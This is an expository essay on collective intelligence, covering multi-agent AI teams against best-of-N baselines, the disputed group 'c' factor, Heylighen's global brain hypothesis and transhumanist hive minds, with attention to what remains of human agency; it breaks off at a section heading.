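# Collective intelligence among AI systems and the role left for human decisions

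## Collective intelligence, AI agents and human agency defined

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to achieve what its best member could not achieve alone. Wikipedia is the usual example. Its volunteers have written an encyclopedia that none of them could have written alone. Psychologists study the same ability in small teams, and systems theorists have long imagined it on a planetary scale, in a network that links people and machines. More recently, engineers have begun to build groups whose members are all AI systems. It is an open question whether these groups do better than their members and, if they do, what people would still decide.

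A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and these normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is the text the model has to work with at a given moment, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages, and it changes constantly. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, and acting on the results. A swarm is a group of many agents that work at the same time and can exchange messages. Its members are often copies of one model with the same weights, so any difference in the information available to them must come from their contexts.

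### The condition a group must meet

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, turn the definition into an inequality, which they wrote for an experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what member i produces working alone, max fᵢ is the best of those solo results, and g is the group's result. I is the interaction structure, meaning who can read whose work, in what order, and how the contributions become one result.

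The definition includes the interaction structure, I, because what a group can do depends on more than its members' abilities. Suppose four people each hold a quarter of a map. They can find the way when they sit around one table, but not when they are in separate rooms. Their abilities are the same in both cases, so only the interaction structure can account for the difference. Li and colleagues point out that agents that never read each other's output amount to n independent agents, however capable each one is. Adding members, or replacing them with better ones, therefore does not guarantee collective intelligence.

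The "best member" in the inequality can also mean either the member with the best overall score or the best member on each question. Suppose one student can answer every chemistry question and no history question, another student is the reverse, and an exam is half chemistry and half history. Each scores 50% alone, but together they score 100% if they pass each question to the one who knows the answer. The pair beats its best member over the whole exam, but on any single question it does no better than the student who knows the answer. Tests of AI systems generally report a score over many questions, so they use the first, more lenient reading.

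### Three baselines

Researchers on human teams distinguish weak synergy, where a team does better than its average member, from strong synergy, where it does better than its best member (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, *Collective intelligence in teams*, 2022). If three people would score 40, 60 and 80 alone and score 70 together, they have only weak synergy, because they beat their average of 60 but not the best member's 80. Teams of language models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) also lacked strong synergy, falling between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member even when the researchers told them which member was the expert.

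Only strong synergy satisfies the inequality, but for AI agents even that bar is too low, because a group also gets more attempts. Take a task at which an agent succeeds one time in ten. Run ten agents on it in separate rooms, with no messages between them. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.35, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

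The "group" has gone from 10% to 65% without any cooperation between agents. A communicating team must therefore beat the baseline of best-of-N, the best result from N agents working separately, at equal cost.

The arithmetic assumes that the attempts fail independently of one another and that somebody can recognise a success. If all ten agents make the same mistake, ten are no better than one. Recognising a success is easy with a puzzle, since one can check the solution, but with a medical diagnosis it may be as hard as the task itself. A majority vote would not help here, because nine of the ten answers will typically be wrong.

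Psychologists met the same problem seventy years ago. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, reexamined an experiment by Shaw that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. Shaw had given three river-crossing and disc-moving puzzles to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. On one puzzle, 3 of the 21 individuals (14%) and 3 of the 5 groups (60%) succeeded. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the individual success rate and k is the size of the group, gives 46% without any discussion, and with five groups the remaining gap could easily be chance. On another puzzle, the formula gave 33% against an observed 40%. It failed on the third puzzle, which no individual solved, because it predicted zero but three of the five groups succeeded.

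Lorge and Solomon proposed a second model to explain that excess. In this model, a group can solve a two-stage puzzle when one member can do only the first stage and another only the second. They chose the proportions of such people to fit Shaw's results, so the good fit is weak evidence for the model. Still, the model shows how cooperation, unlike repetition, can produce a solution that no member could have reached alone. Lorge and Solomon attributed this to pooled ability rather than interaction, but it counts as collective intelligence under the inequality because the person who finishes the puzzle has to get the solution to the first stage from someone else.

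"Equal cost" also needs careful counting, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a way to do it. If five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, they make ten calls to the model, but in the second round each agent also has to process its four peers' answers. If a question is about as long as an answer, the whole debate uses as many tokens as twenty separate attempts. The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. *PACE* reworks results by Choi and colleagues on 14 pairings of a model with a test. A debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single run and 74.7% for a plain majority vote over five separate answers, which used fewer tokens than the debate.

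Some teams do meet this standard. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a method that searches for good team designs by trial and selection. Its teams solved 42.7% of a set of software-repair problems. A single agent run ten separate times, with the same automatic judge picking the best run, solved 37.8% and used more tokens.

### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this overlap in a single number, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, the best-known measurement of collective intelligence in people, Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for such a number in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations,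 and then played checkers against a computer.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A single factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. A group's c predicted its result at checkers with a correlation of 0.52. Neither the average nor the highest individual intelligence in the group significantly predicted that result. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people and an architectural design task at the end, had nearly the same results. Groups with a high c had members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and they shared speaking turns more evenly. They also had more women, which the researchers attribute largely to women's higher scores on the emotion test.

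Because c compares groups with one another, a group can rank high on it and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. The study is therefore evidence that interaction matters, but it does not test the inequality.

Researchers disagree about the factor itself. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. How a group worked together was the best predictor of c, ahead of its members' skill; Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) puts the ratio at about two to one. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that c explains little of the performance on many tasks, and that participants who made no effort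 may have inflated even that. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data do not support the point about effort. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, hold that members' intelligence drives group scores, accounting for around 80% of the differences between groups on their figures.

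The most damaging finding, reported by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) in *g versus c*, is that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed in part or in full. The large meta-analysis does not settle this, because it covered only studies by Woolley's team, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) note in *High-performing teams*. When the 2021 review pooled the available samples, c predicted later group performance with a correlation of 0.26, half the original figure. The correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.06, but that estimate came from five samples, and older reviews had put it at 0.28. In Rowe's own experiment with 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. Woolley and her colleagues have also changed their position somewhat. In *The Structure of Collective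 Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now fit a dataset of the same size with three components (memory, attention and reasoning) under a general factor.

So it is far from established that groups have a single general ability. This matters less for AI agents than it might seem, because a team can outperform its best member at one task without being good at everything.

### A poll, a firm and a market

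A poll of identical copies tests how well the definition sorts actual cases. Five copies of one model get the same question, and the majority answer wins. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the five answers should match and the poll adds nothing. If it picks with some randomness, the answers differ and the vote helps, as in the rise from 67.0% to 74.7% above. Read literally, the inequality then holds, with vote counting as the interaction structure, but no copy has used anything that another copy produced. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, would classify this as the wisdom of crowds, which aggregates independent judgements, and reserve "collective intelligence" for groups whose members interact and adapt to each other. The best-of-N baseline leads to the same conclusion, because the poll is just N separate attempts with a rule for picking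 among them.

Letting the copies talk does not by itself change that. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same input, their messages cannot add any information about the right answer. Discussion can still improve the answer by giving the models more computation to spend on the problem, but making more separate attempts also provides more computation.

A firm that builds aircraft passes easily, since no employee could build one alone. Its interaction structure is most of what people mean by management; *Collective intelligence in teams and organizations* (Woolley, Aggarwal and Malone, 2015) lists strategy, structure, processes, rewards and people. Ten bakers who share a building but each bake their own loaves may not pass, because ten separate bakeries could turn out as much bread. Li and colleagues add to their inequality that the group must succeed "without a predefined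 interaction hierarchy or protocol", which an organisation chart is. The clause makes sense for their experiment, which tested whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously. But it is better to drop it from a general definition, because it would exclude every company and hospital, and nearly every AI team that engineers have designed.

A market is the hardest of the three cases because the inequality needs a scale on which to compare the group with its members, and traders have no common task that would supply one. If frost ruins part of a coffee harvest, the growers know, the price rises, and roasters on another continent buy less without ever hearing about the frost. No trader has all the knowledge that goes into that adjustment, which suggests that the market satisfies the inequality. Whether it does depends on the scale an observer picks. The market may spread scarce coffee among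 buyers better than any single planner among the traders could, but it may forecast next year's price less accurately than one well-informed trader.

### Human agency

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result for a firm or a swarm too, and the inequality doesn't specify who. A group could satisfy it while pursuing something that no person wants. Human agency therefore needs its own definition. It is the ability of people, alone or together, to set aims, choose between real options and reverse a choice. An option is real if the person could take it and knows enough to compare it with the others. To reverse a choice, a person needs permission, time, money and often skill.

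A person can keep one of these abilities while losing another. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find her a flat near her daughter. The agent goes through four hundred listings, discards all but one by criteria she never sees, negotiates a price and asks her to approve. She set the aim but has lost most of the choice, because she can only accept or reject the one flat she is shown. If the contract lets her withdraw within two weeks at no cost, she can still reverse the decision. Once those two weeks have passed and she has sold her old home, she no longer can, even though she set the aim and signed the contract herself.

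The words "alone or together" matter because people hold some of these abilities only as a group. A town's residents can vote to move its hospital, but none of them can move it alone. They can lose that ability even if each remains as free as before to make private choices.

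## The global brain in systems theory

Humanity as a whole is the largest group anyone has proposed as a case of collective intelligence. According to the global brain hypothesis, people and machines joined by the internet form one planetary information-processing system, which could eventually solve problems that no person could. The idea is older than the internet. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, is both its main historian and its main advocate. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* sorts earlier thinkers into organicists, encyclopedists and emergentists, who disagree about what the "brain" would be.

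### An organ, a memory or a mind

Organicists regard society as a living body, with roads for arteries and communication lines for nerves. Its brain is whatever part takes in signals and steers the whole. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the comparison at length, but he noted that an animal thinks and feels with one part of its body, while every member of a society is conscious. He found no social organ that did the thinking for the rest. The biologist Gregory Stock revived the comparison in *Metaman* (1993), in which technology ties people into a planetary organism.

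Encyclopedists saw the global brain as a memory that stores and retrieves knowledge, while people do the thinking. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and anyone on Earth could consult it. Wells expected the shared understanding to bring peace. Heylighen considers Wikipedia close to what Wells had in mind, though still far from an active brain.

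Emergentists expect the global brain to develop a mind. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that consciousness grows with complexity, by which he meant the number of connections among a system's parts. Evolution would therefore lead from living things to the noosphere, a planetary network of thought and communication in which minds unite. Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, gave a simpler version in a 1982 book, for which he coined the phrase "global brain". He and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress pointed out that a brain has about ten billion neurons and that the Earth would soon have about ten billion people. Heylighen replies that the accepted number of neurons is now closer to a hundred billion. Even an exact match would prove little, because neurons must be connected to make a brain.

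Heylighen criticizes all three groups. Organicists overlook conflict and so tend to defend the existing order, as the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa did when he told rebellious plebeians that the hands should not rise against the other organs. Encyclopedists rely too much on planning, and emergentists assume that a mind will appear if people communicate enough. None of these thinkers supplies a mechanism, so Heylighen turns to the work of the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin for one.

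### Turchin's metasystem transition

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin introduced the metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. The standard example is the origin of multicellular life, when cells that had lived alone became parts of a body and signals from the rest of the body began to regulate what each one did.

Turchin described the history of the nervous system as a series of such steps, which web3.lu's *Metasystem Transition* lists in order. Control of position gives an animal motion, control of motion gives irritability (the capacity to respond to a stimulus), and control of irritability gives reflexes. Association, thought and culture follow. An animal with fixed reflexes always responds to a stimulus in the same way. One that learns by association controls its reflexes, because experience can change which stimulus triggers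 which response. Thought goes further because a thinker can combine ideas that experience has never brought together.

Turchin expected the next step to join people into a "super-being" through direct connections between their nervous systems. *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1995) also presents the theory as a way to anticipate the next level of organisation. In 1996 Heylighen founded a Global Brain Group with the mathematician Ben Goertzel, who had his own version of the idea.

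### A web that learns from its readers

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) applied Turchin's ladder to the internet. Web authors then decided by hand which pages to link, and none of them could know more than a tiny part of the web. Heylighen and Bollen proposed that links should instead change with use, modelled on Hebb's rule, by which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active in close succession.

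A companion paper, Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, supplies the rules:

- Frequency: when a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- Transitivity: if the reader continues from B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: each time a reader follows a link, the link in the opposite direction gains 0.3.

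For example, three pages might cover gardens, bees and honey. The author has linked Gardens to Bees and Bees to Honey, and both links start with a strength of 5. All other links start at 0, and a page shows a link only if its strength is at least 5. Ten readers go from Gardens to Bees and on to Honey. Twenty more then go straight from Gardens to Honey.

| Link | At the start | After the first ten readers | After twenty more |
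|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens → Bees | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Bees → Honey | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Gardens → Honey | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Bees → Gardens | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Honey → Bees | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Honey → Gardens | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The twenty later readers can take the shortcut only because the first ten raised its strength to 5, and by the end it is the strongest link. The Honey page also shows a link to Gardens that no author wrote and no reader has yet followed. No rule reduces a link's strength, so a neglected link becomes weaker only relative to the others.

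Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns. Links began with small random strengths, and each word's page showed its ten strongest links. In two experiments, about 1,200 volunteers browsed the network by repeatedly choosing the word they most associated with the one on the page. The list for "mind" at first included "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 selections across the network, "thought" and "idea" were at the top. In the second experiment, the transitivity and symmetry rules had introduced at least 6 of the 20 strongest links before volunteers began to choose them. The two experiments started from different random strengths, but the word clusters they produced overlapped by 76%.

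Words with many incoming links attracted more visitors, whose visits strengthened those links, while words outside the popular cluster had little chance of developing good links. The symmetry rule, which Bollen and Heylighen added in the second experiment, reduced this "attractor effect" because every strong link into the cluster produced a weaker one leading out.

The experiment shows that a network following simple rules can learn associations that people already share. Nobody compared the network with lists one careful person could have written, so the experiment does not show collective intelligence as the previous section defined it.

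Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web to think as well as learn, and proposed a method called spreading activation. A search gives some pages an initial activation, each page passes part of it along its links in proportion to their strength, and pages that receive it from several others rank highest. If someone searches for why a dog keeps licking a mirror and no page mentions that habit, activation could still spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and reach a page about animals that like to touch glass surfaces. At a later stage the web would form its own rules. If most mirror-licking dogs on record also had a certain nervous disease, it could infer that the habit was a symptom.

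People would be part of this system as well as its users. When the web detected missing information, it would send a question to the person most likely to know the answer. Heylighen and Bollen suggest that people might have to contribute knowledge to use the system, and they expect that neural implants will eventually let thoughts pass between brain and web.

### The argument and its premises

Without the biological comparisons, the case for a global brain comes to this:

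1. People and their machines form one information-processing system.
2. That system learns as a brain does.
3. Evolution favours the integration of separate parts into larger wholes.
4. Therefore a higher level of intelligence will appear, with people as its components.

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) gives the fullest defence of the first premise. It matches the functions of a nervous system to parts of society: sensing to reporters and researchers, interpretation to experts, memory to libraries, decision-making to governments and markets, and action to executives. But one could make a similar list for France or a large company, so the list does not explain why the whole planet should count as one system.

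Heylighen's explanation uses autopoiesis, a term for systems that produce their own components. A country imports people, goods and knowledge that it did not produce, whereas global society produces all of these itself. The biologists who coined the term, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, would reserve it for biological organisms. Heylighen concedes that society is less like an ant colony than like a sponge, whose cells can survive on their own. He writes that the important question is whether it is useful to model society as if it were an organism.

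That is a reasonable position, but it weakens the argument. An economist can usefully model a firm as if it were one person without expecting it to become conscious. *What is the noosphere?* (Vidal, 2024), a later paper from the Brussels group, separates two meanings of Teilhard's word: a planetary superorganism, and a sphere of mind that stores, processes and spreads information. The internet plainly does what the second meaning describes, and one can accept that without believing in a planetary superorganism.

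The second premise is weak because brains correct their errors, and Bollen and Heylighen admit that the web had no mechanism for doing so. In their description of the process, knowledge guides an animal's behaviour, the animal perceives what its behaviour has caused, and it adjusts its knowledge. Their rules do not supply such a mechanism, because they strengthen whatever readers choose. A popular page of false medical advice would gain links as quickly as a page of sound advice. Bollen and Heylighen suggest counting a visit only if the reader stays on the page for a while, or asking readers to rate what they find, but both methods measure satisfaction rather than accuracy.

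In *Glimpsing the Global Brain*, a recorded conversation (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), Heylighen distinguishes the directed signals of a brain, which strengthens connections that have worked, from stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Termites add mud where other termites have dropped some, and Wikipedia's editors build on text that others have left. Much of what people do together online works this way. It can produce impressive results, but it is weak evidence that the internet learns as a brain does.

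Evolution supports the third premise even less. Heylighen himself reports that biologists agree separate organisms have sometimes merged into larger ones, but only rarely, because free riders can benefit from the work of others without contributing. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) concludes that human societies are only weakly integrated because their members compete as well as cooperate. Unlike sterile ants, people have offspring of their own to favour, so the interests of an organisation continually conflict with those of its members. *Human society* (1995) makes this point and was published by Principia Cybernetica, the project on which Heylighen and Turchin worked together.

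Heylighen's solution to free riding is conformist pressure. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its views on the minority, and a free rider is usually alone. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete other groups. Cooperation spreads along with communication until it covers the globe.

This mechanism needs rival groups, which become fewer as groups merge, until at the scale of the planet there are none. Multicellular life arose independently at least 25 times on Earth, according to Noema's *From Biosphere To Technosphere*, and natural selection could then eliminate the bodies that worked badly. Selection cannot favour well-organised global societies in the same way, because there is only one and no population of planets to select from.

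Heylighen argues that a superorganism needs neither reproduction nor selection from outside. He points out that a childless aunt is alive although she has not reproduced, and that the parts of an economy select one another, because a supplier with poor products loses its customers. The aunt example shows that a society could count as alive, but not how it would come to work well. The aunt has working organs because a long line of her ancestors did reproduce. Selection among suppliers is a real pressure, but it improves each part's service to its customers, not the state of the whole. A bank can serve its clients well and still contribute to a speculative bubble. Heylighen himself lists bubbles and pollution among the failures that a market cannot correct without a government.

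In the 2021 conversation, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson asked Heylighen how agents that each follow their own adaptive strategy come to form an adaptive whole. Heylighen answered with stigmergy and neural signalling. Both mechanisms explain how parts can coordinate, but not why the parts would serve a common good, since free riders and cartels coordinate too.

Conflicts of interest are milder over knowledge. Heylighen and Bollen observe that knowledge, unlike land or oil, does not shrink when people share it, so everyone gains by adding to the common store. The exceptions they name are information that controls access to something scarce and inventions whose developers want to be paid. They write that the obstacles to merging everyone's goals and values into one "global good" are so large that prediction is impossible.

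Networks have pooled a great deal of human knowledge, and better ones could pool more. This does not show that a new level of intelligence will form above people, least of all one with aims of its own. Vidal writes that a growing number of evolutionary scientists are "recognizing and debating" a planetary superorganism as a major transition, but at present they seem to be debating the idea more than recognizing it.

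The theory's forecasts also have a mixed record. In 2007 Heylighen expected most of the developments he described to arrive within 10 to 20 years. Constant wireless access and computers that understand speech have arrived, but a global consensus about values and the automated tunnels he thought might carry shopping to people's basements have not.

### A system that nobody commands

If such a system formed, nobody would be in charge of it. Heylighen compares it to a market, which no single trader controls. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), he writes that its goals would be those of humanity and that an intelligent web would only give advice, which people could accept or reject. On this account, people would keep every part of human agency. Their combined preferences would set the aims, each person would choose among the suggestions, and the global brain would cease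 to exist if everyone stopped using the network.

That last safeguard is weaker than it looks, because Heylighen also argues that those who take part will gain such an advantage that the rest must imitate them or fall behind. In 2007 he called global integration "inescapable". The two claims are compatible if people can reverse the choice only as a group, since anyone who stopped first would be at a disadvantage. They would need an institution to act together, and Heylighen proposes a supranational body that represents all users, similar to the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards.

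In the same text he dismisses the fear that artificial intelligence will replace people. He argues that evolution builds on what already works, and that a brain plus something else will always be greater than the something else alone. But adding a member to a group can make its results worse, as when teams of language models performed worse than their best member. Whether a person improves a machine's work depends on the task and on how the two interact, which his formula leaves out.

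Many readers have feared that "superorganism" is a polite word for a totalitarian state in which individuals matter no more than cells. Heylighen replies in Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism* (2000) and at greater length in 2007. He argues that existing trends lead towards more freedom, because the division of labour gives people more occupations to choose from. Integration would mainly restrain the powerful, because organisations that depend on one another find it harder to dominate. The Soviet Union, in his view, was the opposite of a superorganism. Its planners issued commands with little feedback about the results and could not work out how many shoes people needed, and the economy's inefficiency helped to bring the system down.

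He answers the related fear of a hive in which everybody thinks alike with requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to counter the disturbances it faces. A society of identical people would have too few responses, so the superorganism would do best to let individuals go their own way. Even an ant colony needs some nonconformists, because if every ant followed the existing trails, the colony would starve once the food at the end of them ran out.

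The reply is effective against the crudest version of the fear, because a planetary system run by fixed orders from a central authority would probably fail for the reasons Heylighen gives. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Ronfeldt rejects the superorganism model but welcomes the clarification that healthy organisms rely on feedback and decentralised parts.

The argument is much less convincing as a guarantee of freedom, because it shows only that some kinds of tyranny are inefficient. Inefficient tyrannies can last for decades, as the Soviet one did. Better feedback could also help a tyrant. If Soviet planners failed because they knew too little about what people wanted and did, a network that records what everyone reads and buys would remove one of their difficulties.

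Ashby's law does not protect individual choice either. It requires a system to have varied responses, which is possible even if the system's parts have no choice. The human body, for example, has many kinds of cell, but no cell chooses its role. The law is also in tension with Heylighen's account of free riders, in which cooperation depends on pressure to conform. The pressure he describes acts on beliefs, ideas and morals as well as rules, which weakens the possible reply that people need to agree only on common rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, and can otherwise do as they like.

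The reply also assumes that nobody owns the network. Heylighen saw in 2000 that it would be hard to get millions of separate servers to use the same method for sharing what they had learned about links. The easy solution, he wrote, was one huge central database fed by the browsing of millions of people, like those search engines already kept. He thought this fit poorly with the idea of a distributed brain and expected it to be a short-term solution at best. Whoever held such a database could decide which links people saw, and the comparison with a market that nobody commands would no longer apply.

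*The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017), the introduction to a collection of papers on the global brain, is more practical. The collection covers political, economic and philosophical challenges as well as opportunities, and it aims to guide the transition towards a sustainable society that empowers diversity. If the transition needs guidance, integration alone will not produce freedom and diversity, which also depend on what people decide along the way.

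## Hive minds and merged minds in transhumanist writing

Heylighen expected people to guide the global brain from outside, by accepting or rejecting its advice. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind, have proposed that people join the network and take part in its decisions. If they joined closely enough, they would form a hive mind, a group whose members share so much thought or control that they may count as one mind.

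In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces might become so intimate that a computer's user counts as superhuman, and biologists might improve the brain directly.

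Vinge called the two routes through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. He thought them much easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. Some of his proposals were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He also wanted local networks to make human teams "more effective than their component members", which is close to the definition of collective intelligence used here. He warned that in politics such software would just enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

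Vernor Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building artificial intelligence, but he ended up claiming only that it might give people more options. He warned that amplified individuals could become a sinister elite, and that they would bring a competitive streak that evolution had made deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

In *Networking in the Mind Age*, the futurist Alexander Chislenko argued that people would fit awkwardly into a network of machines. A robot that slips on a banana peel can send the experience to the nearest of the network's many knowledge processors, which combines it with other robots' experience and sends a better rule to all of them. People can't transfer what they know directly, and they communicate slowly. Chislenko expected property, privacy and security to divide the network into compartments, which would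 keep it from becoming a superorganism. It would have no centre and no single self, and it would escape human control. A person who wanted to understand it would have to change their own mind "beyond recognition". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a say in decisions by joining the network, because the mind that has the say may no longer be theirs in any sense they would care about.

### Degrees of union

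Anders Sandberg's *We, Borg* gives the most detailed account of how such a union might work. The title refers to the Borg, a race in *Star Trek* whose members obey one collective mind. Sandberg thinks the most important properties of the links between members are their bandwidth, or how much information they carry, and their arrangement, or who is connected to whom. Speech has low bandwidth and mostly conveys conclusions. A faster link could also convey the reasoning behind them, and at the extreme all the brains would form a single neural network. Sandberg doubts that there is a sharp line between a group of individuals and one mind. The philosopher John Danaher, who defends hivemind societies, adds that a society's reasoning and its experience can each be unified to a different degree.

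It helps to look at what the members share to see what each can still decide, since this can't be inferred from bandwidth. Suppose five climbers, including Marta and Jonas, have linked their brains and must choose whether to continue to a summit.

| What they share | What happens on the mountain | What Marta can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | She remembers an avalanche that only Jonas saw | Whether to continue, with better information |
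| Perception | She feels the ice crack under Jonas's boots | Whether to continue, with better information |
| Goals | She wants the summit because the group wants it | How to reach the summit, but not whether to try |
| A single will | Five bodies turn back together | Nothing |

If the members of Marta's climbing club linked their minds and came to have a single will, Marta could no longer make an individual decision, because nobody would be left who could decide differently. But she may lose the most important part of that ability before the wills merge, if the link makes her want whatever the others want. Members of an ordinary climbing club share a goal, but each of them can still conclude that the summit isn't worth the risk and go home. Marta couldn't reach that conclusion, so her agreement would no longer be evidence that the plan is good.

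Sandberg suggests that close links could sometimes improve group judgement. Human groups are prone to groupthink, in which a consensus drifts from reality because nobody questions it. If members could inspect the reasoning behind each other's views, they might find mistakes more easily. This works only while members still have different views. Sandberg also warns that a hive which has to keep its members in line may suppress dissent, and that false ideas would spread through it very quickly.

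The arrangement of links matters too. If each of 1,024 members had a direct link to every other, the hive would need 523,776 links, and most would be idle most of the time. Sandberg mentions the hypercube, a layout that needs only 5,120 links. Each member is linked to ten others, and a message can reach anyone in at most ten steps. Somebody or something has to decide who is connected to whom, and Sandberg suggests special organising members or a market. Whoever controls the connections could make sure that Marta's opinions reach only people who already agree with her, without changing those opinions.

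Full fusion may also be a poor way to solve problems. Goertzel, in *Is a Human Borg-Mind Inevitable?*, compares it with computer programs that evolve solutions by trial and selection. These often work better when several populations develop separately and the program then picks the best results. He therefore expects a network of tightly bound group minds that occasionally merge or exchange members. This gives a reason to preserve differences between groups, but not between the people inside each group.

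### The mindplex

Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, had earlier imagined an intelligent internet that he called the World Wide Brain. People would use it through screens at first and might eventually fuse with it. In a later paper, *Mindplexes*, he looked for a form of union that would leave its members intact. A mindplex is a system of minds in which each member has its own consciousness and control over itself, as does the whole. Neither level dominates the other, whereas in a healthy human mind the whole dominates its parts, and in a society the individuals dominate the group.

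Goertzel illustrates the idea with Novamente, an AI system he was then designing. One Novamente cannot send a thought directly to another, because each of its concepts gets its meaning from links to other concepts, which depend on further links. Sending one thought exactly could require copying the whole mind. His solution is a server with a vocabulary of standard concepts. To describe someone as "crazy", a Novamente can use the server's concept of craziness, or it can build its own from the server's concepts of "interesting", "unusual" and "dangerous".

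Human brains would probably have the same difficulty. Marta's idea of danger depends on her own falls and on what her father taught her about snow, so Jonas would not understand it through a fast link alone. They would also need a shared vocabulary, or years of practice with each other's minds.

Goertzel then proposes to give the vocabulary server feelings and goals of its own. Its mind would hold a kind of average of the community's ideas, and it would influence every member through the language they use. In a global mindplex, an AI system would play a similar role for people. He stresses that it would not force anyone to do anything, but people who wanted to use the shared databases and vocabularies would have to take part in its activities. He thinks this need not be more oppressive than belonging to a social group today.

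Comparing the server to a language is reasonable up to a point, since people already depend on languages they did not choose. But English has no goals. A server with goals could make some ideas easy to express and others hard, without forbidding any. Members would still make choices, but they would have trouble noticing which options the server had made hard to think about.

### A member who can no longer leave

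Suppose the five climbers keep their link after the expedition. In the first year they share only memories, and Marta can disconnect whenever she likes, losing only her access to the others' memories. Over the next ten years the five divide up their mental work. Jonas reads maps for everyone, Marta recognises faces, and the others plan and calculate. When Marta then wants to leave, she finds that she can't plan a week without them.

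Sandberg anticipates this, suggesting that a loose union may be reversible, although former members might struggle to understand what they thought while they belonged to it. A closer one may require a permanent link, because its members depend on each other for many mental processes. In the first year, Marta consented to a union she could leave. It gradually became one she couldn't, and she never agreed to that change.

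Marta's choice differs from other irreversible choices to which people can meaningfully consent, such as giving a brother a kidney. The donor can't have the kidney back, but he can still regret the operation and make every later decision for himself. Marta has given up part of the ability she would need to make later decisions. The group's aims may also change after she joins. Sandberg worries that a hive's goals could become incompatible with those of the people who formed it, and he points out that multicellular bodies routinely sacrifice their cells, as when skin cells die to form a protective outer layer.

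Asking Marta again in the tenth year would not settle the matter. If she says she is content, the link may have produced the contentment, and if the others disconnect her to get an independent answer, she may be too impaired to give one. Consent at entry is therefore not enough. She would also need to keep the ability to leave, perhaps by spending a month of every year disconnected and practicing the skills that the others could supply. Sandberg, however, expects a hive to work badly if its members come and go.

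Some people would become members without ever consenting. Sandberg notes that people who grew up linked to a hive would fit into it better than recruits. Vinge suspected that a fast link might work only if it were present while the brain was developing, and suggested experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, the people best able to join would be those who had the choice made for them.

Adults who refused to join a hive might also come under pressure. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. Sandberg is less sure that hives would outcompete everyone else. Single-celled organisms and solitary animals are still the norm in nature, long after multicellular bodies and insect colonies evolved, so there might be room for people who stay out.

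### Human speed and machine speed

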